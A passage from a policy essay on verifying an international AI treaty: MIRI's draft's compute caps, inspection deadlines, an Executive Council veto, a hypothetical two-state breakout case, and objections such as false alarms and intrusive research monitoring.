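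Few signs point only to breakout, but the parties could create more by making lawful exemptions easy to get. MIRI's draft allows exemptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If a laboratory could get an exemption within a few days, it would have little innocent reason to train a large medical model in secret.

A party's response when asked about an ambiguous sign will often reveal more about its intent than the sign itself. A party that is only hedging can switch off its spare chips under inspection and still own them, so it keeps the option of breakout and gives up only some speed. A party about to use those chips would lose much more by switching them off. Refusing such an easy reassurance is therefore better evidence of preparation for breakout than owning the chips.

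It is not conclusive, because a register of data centers can also be used as a list of targets. The drafters say that gathering chips into fewer places would make them easier to disable. A government that feared attack could object on those grounds, as Iran did about its uranium. The objection would be weaker for large data centers, because rivals already know where most of them are. For sensitive sites, such as military ones, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

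### Deadlines with consequences

The Amad file stayed open for ten years. AI training moves so fast that even a few months would be too long. MIRI's draft gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the dispute leads to a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each party can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

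Those periods add up to six days, which would fit within a 29-day breakout. But the articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the Executive Council, the political body that decides whether to inspect. Its initial members are the United States and China, the two countries most able to break out, and its decisions must be unanimous, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, includes the choice between automatic and requested inspections among the features that affect whether a treaty can deter cheating. This veto power is a strong argument for making most inspections automatic.

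Inspectors also need a standard for judging the answers they receive by a deadline. Iran met every deadline in its 2015 road map, but its answers were often unconvincing. An AI agreement could require inspectors to mark each question as resolved, unresolved or a breach at the deadline. Unresolved questions would stay on the record and lead to closer checks.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then concentrate on the suspicious site or staff, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A shutdown is expensive but, unlike an air strike, it can be reversed if the party is innocent.

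### Three findings for two invented states

Many readers of the 2007 estimate on Iran thought its finding about weapons work also applied to enrichment and intentions. Inspectors under an AI agreement could prevent this kind of misreading by reporting capability, past conduct and present intent separately, each with its own confidence level.

Consider two hypothetical states, Norvia and Estara. Each has declared 100,000 chips of the kind in the breakout example.

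Norvia openly keeps 40,000 of its chips in reserve in case the agreement collapses, and several of its legislators want it to leave now. It has also reserved power for two empty buildings. The reserve chips are switched off, and inspectors check them continuously. Norvia's registers have been accurate, and it answered the one formal question it has received in three days.

Estara's leaders praise the agreement and say that all their chips serve customers. But Estara left 4,000 chips out of its first register. Power meters now show that 30,000 chips ran under heavy load for 12 days while the log listed no job. Estara took nine days to respond and said the work was weather forecasting. When inspectors reran the job Estara submitted, the result did not match the fingerprints from the site. Estara has refused interviews with the engineers.

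Inspectors can calculate the most computation Estara could have done. At 40 percent utilization, 30,000 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 12 days, an eighth of a forbidden run. If Estara has saved a partly trained model, it could finish the run in about 25 days using all 100,000 chips.

| Finding | Norvia | Estara |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | About 29 days from a forbidden run once the reserve is on. High confidence | About 25 days, if the missing work was training. Moderate confidence, because there may be more undeclared chips |
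| Past conduct | No breach. High confidence | False or incomplete declarations. High confidence. No run above the cap at the known sites. Moderate confidence |
| Present intent | Hedging, and unlikely to be preparing a breakout. Moderate confidence | About as likely as not to be preparing a breakout. Low confidence |

The two states have almost the same capability, and Norvia's speeches are more worrying than Estara's. Their conduct separates them, but it does not settle what Estara wants. The missing job could have been a secret military project, or a company could have deceived its own government, so confidence in the finding on intent is low.

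The other parties could reasonably demand that Estara switch off the 30,000 chips while inspectors examine the stored data and interview the engineers. They would not yet have grounds to treat Estara as a state that had decided to build superintelligence. They should leave Norvia's reserve alone but keep watching it. Norvia's good conduct is evidence about its current government, and the reserve would still be there if a new government wanted to use it.

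### Objections

Rules for AI could go out of date quickly. According to AMC Insights (2026), the 1997 inspection protocols for chemical weapons still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. MIRI's approved list should age better than a list of bans, since a method that nobody has considered stays forbidden in large runs. The head of the draft's technical body could also change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. An American or Chinese veto could therefore restore an outdated limit just when the two governments trusted each other least. People who could keep the rules current might also be hard to hire. According to AMC Insights, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

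Limits on research raise a more serious problem because the checks used to enforce them can be intrusive. MIRI wants the limits partly because a single better algorithm could suddenly undermine a fixed cap on computing. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. But Scher's catalog of checks includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

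They might also miss a lot, because about half the innovations behind two prominent models needed no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A less intrusive option is to review the code of large training runs for new methods, since researchers need big clusters to get the most from an idea. This scrutinizes training runs more than people, but inspectors cannot review runs in a data center that nobody has found.

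False accusations could destroy the agreement. Suppose inspectors check 200 sites every month, which is 2,400 checks a year. If one check in a hundred wrongly signals a violation, there would be 24 false alarms a year, more than the 20 challenge inspections that MIRI's draft allows in one country. At one in a thousand, there would be two or three. Exact reruns could help lower the rate, and most alarms should end with a private question and a satisfactory answer. But a government that wanted to leave the agreement or attack a rival could still present an unresolved alarm as proof of a violation.

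Parties could reduce that risk by testing the methods before much depends on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them first on exported chips, because the United States already wants to know who has those chips and how they are used. An article in War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement, in which Washington and Beijing would accept limited monitoring only to warn each other of major advances. This agreement would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, but since it would permit large training runs, a false alarm would not amount to an accusation of cheating.
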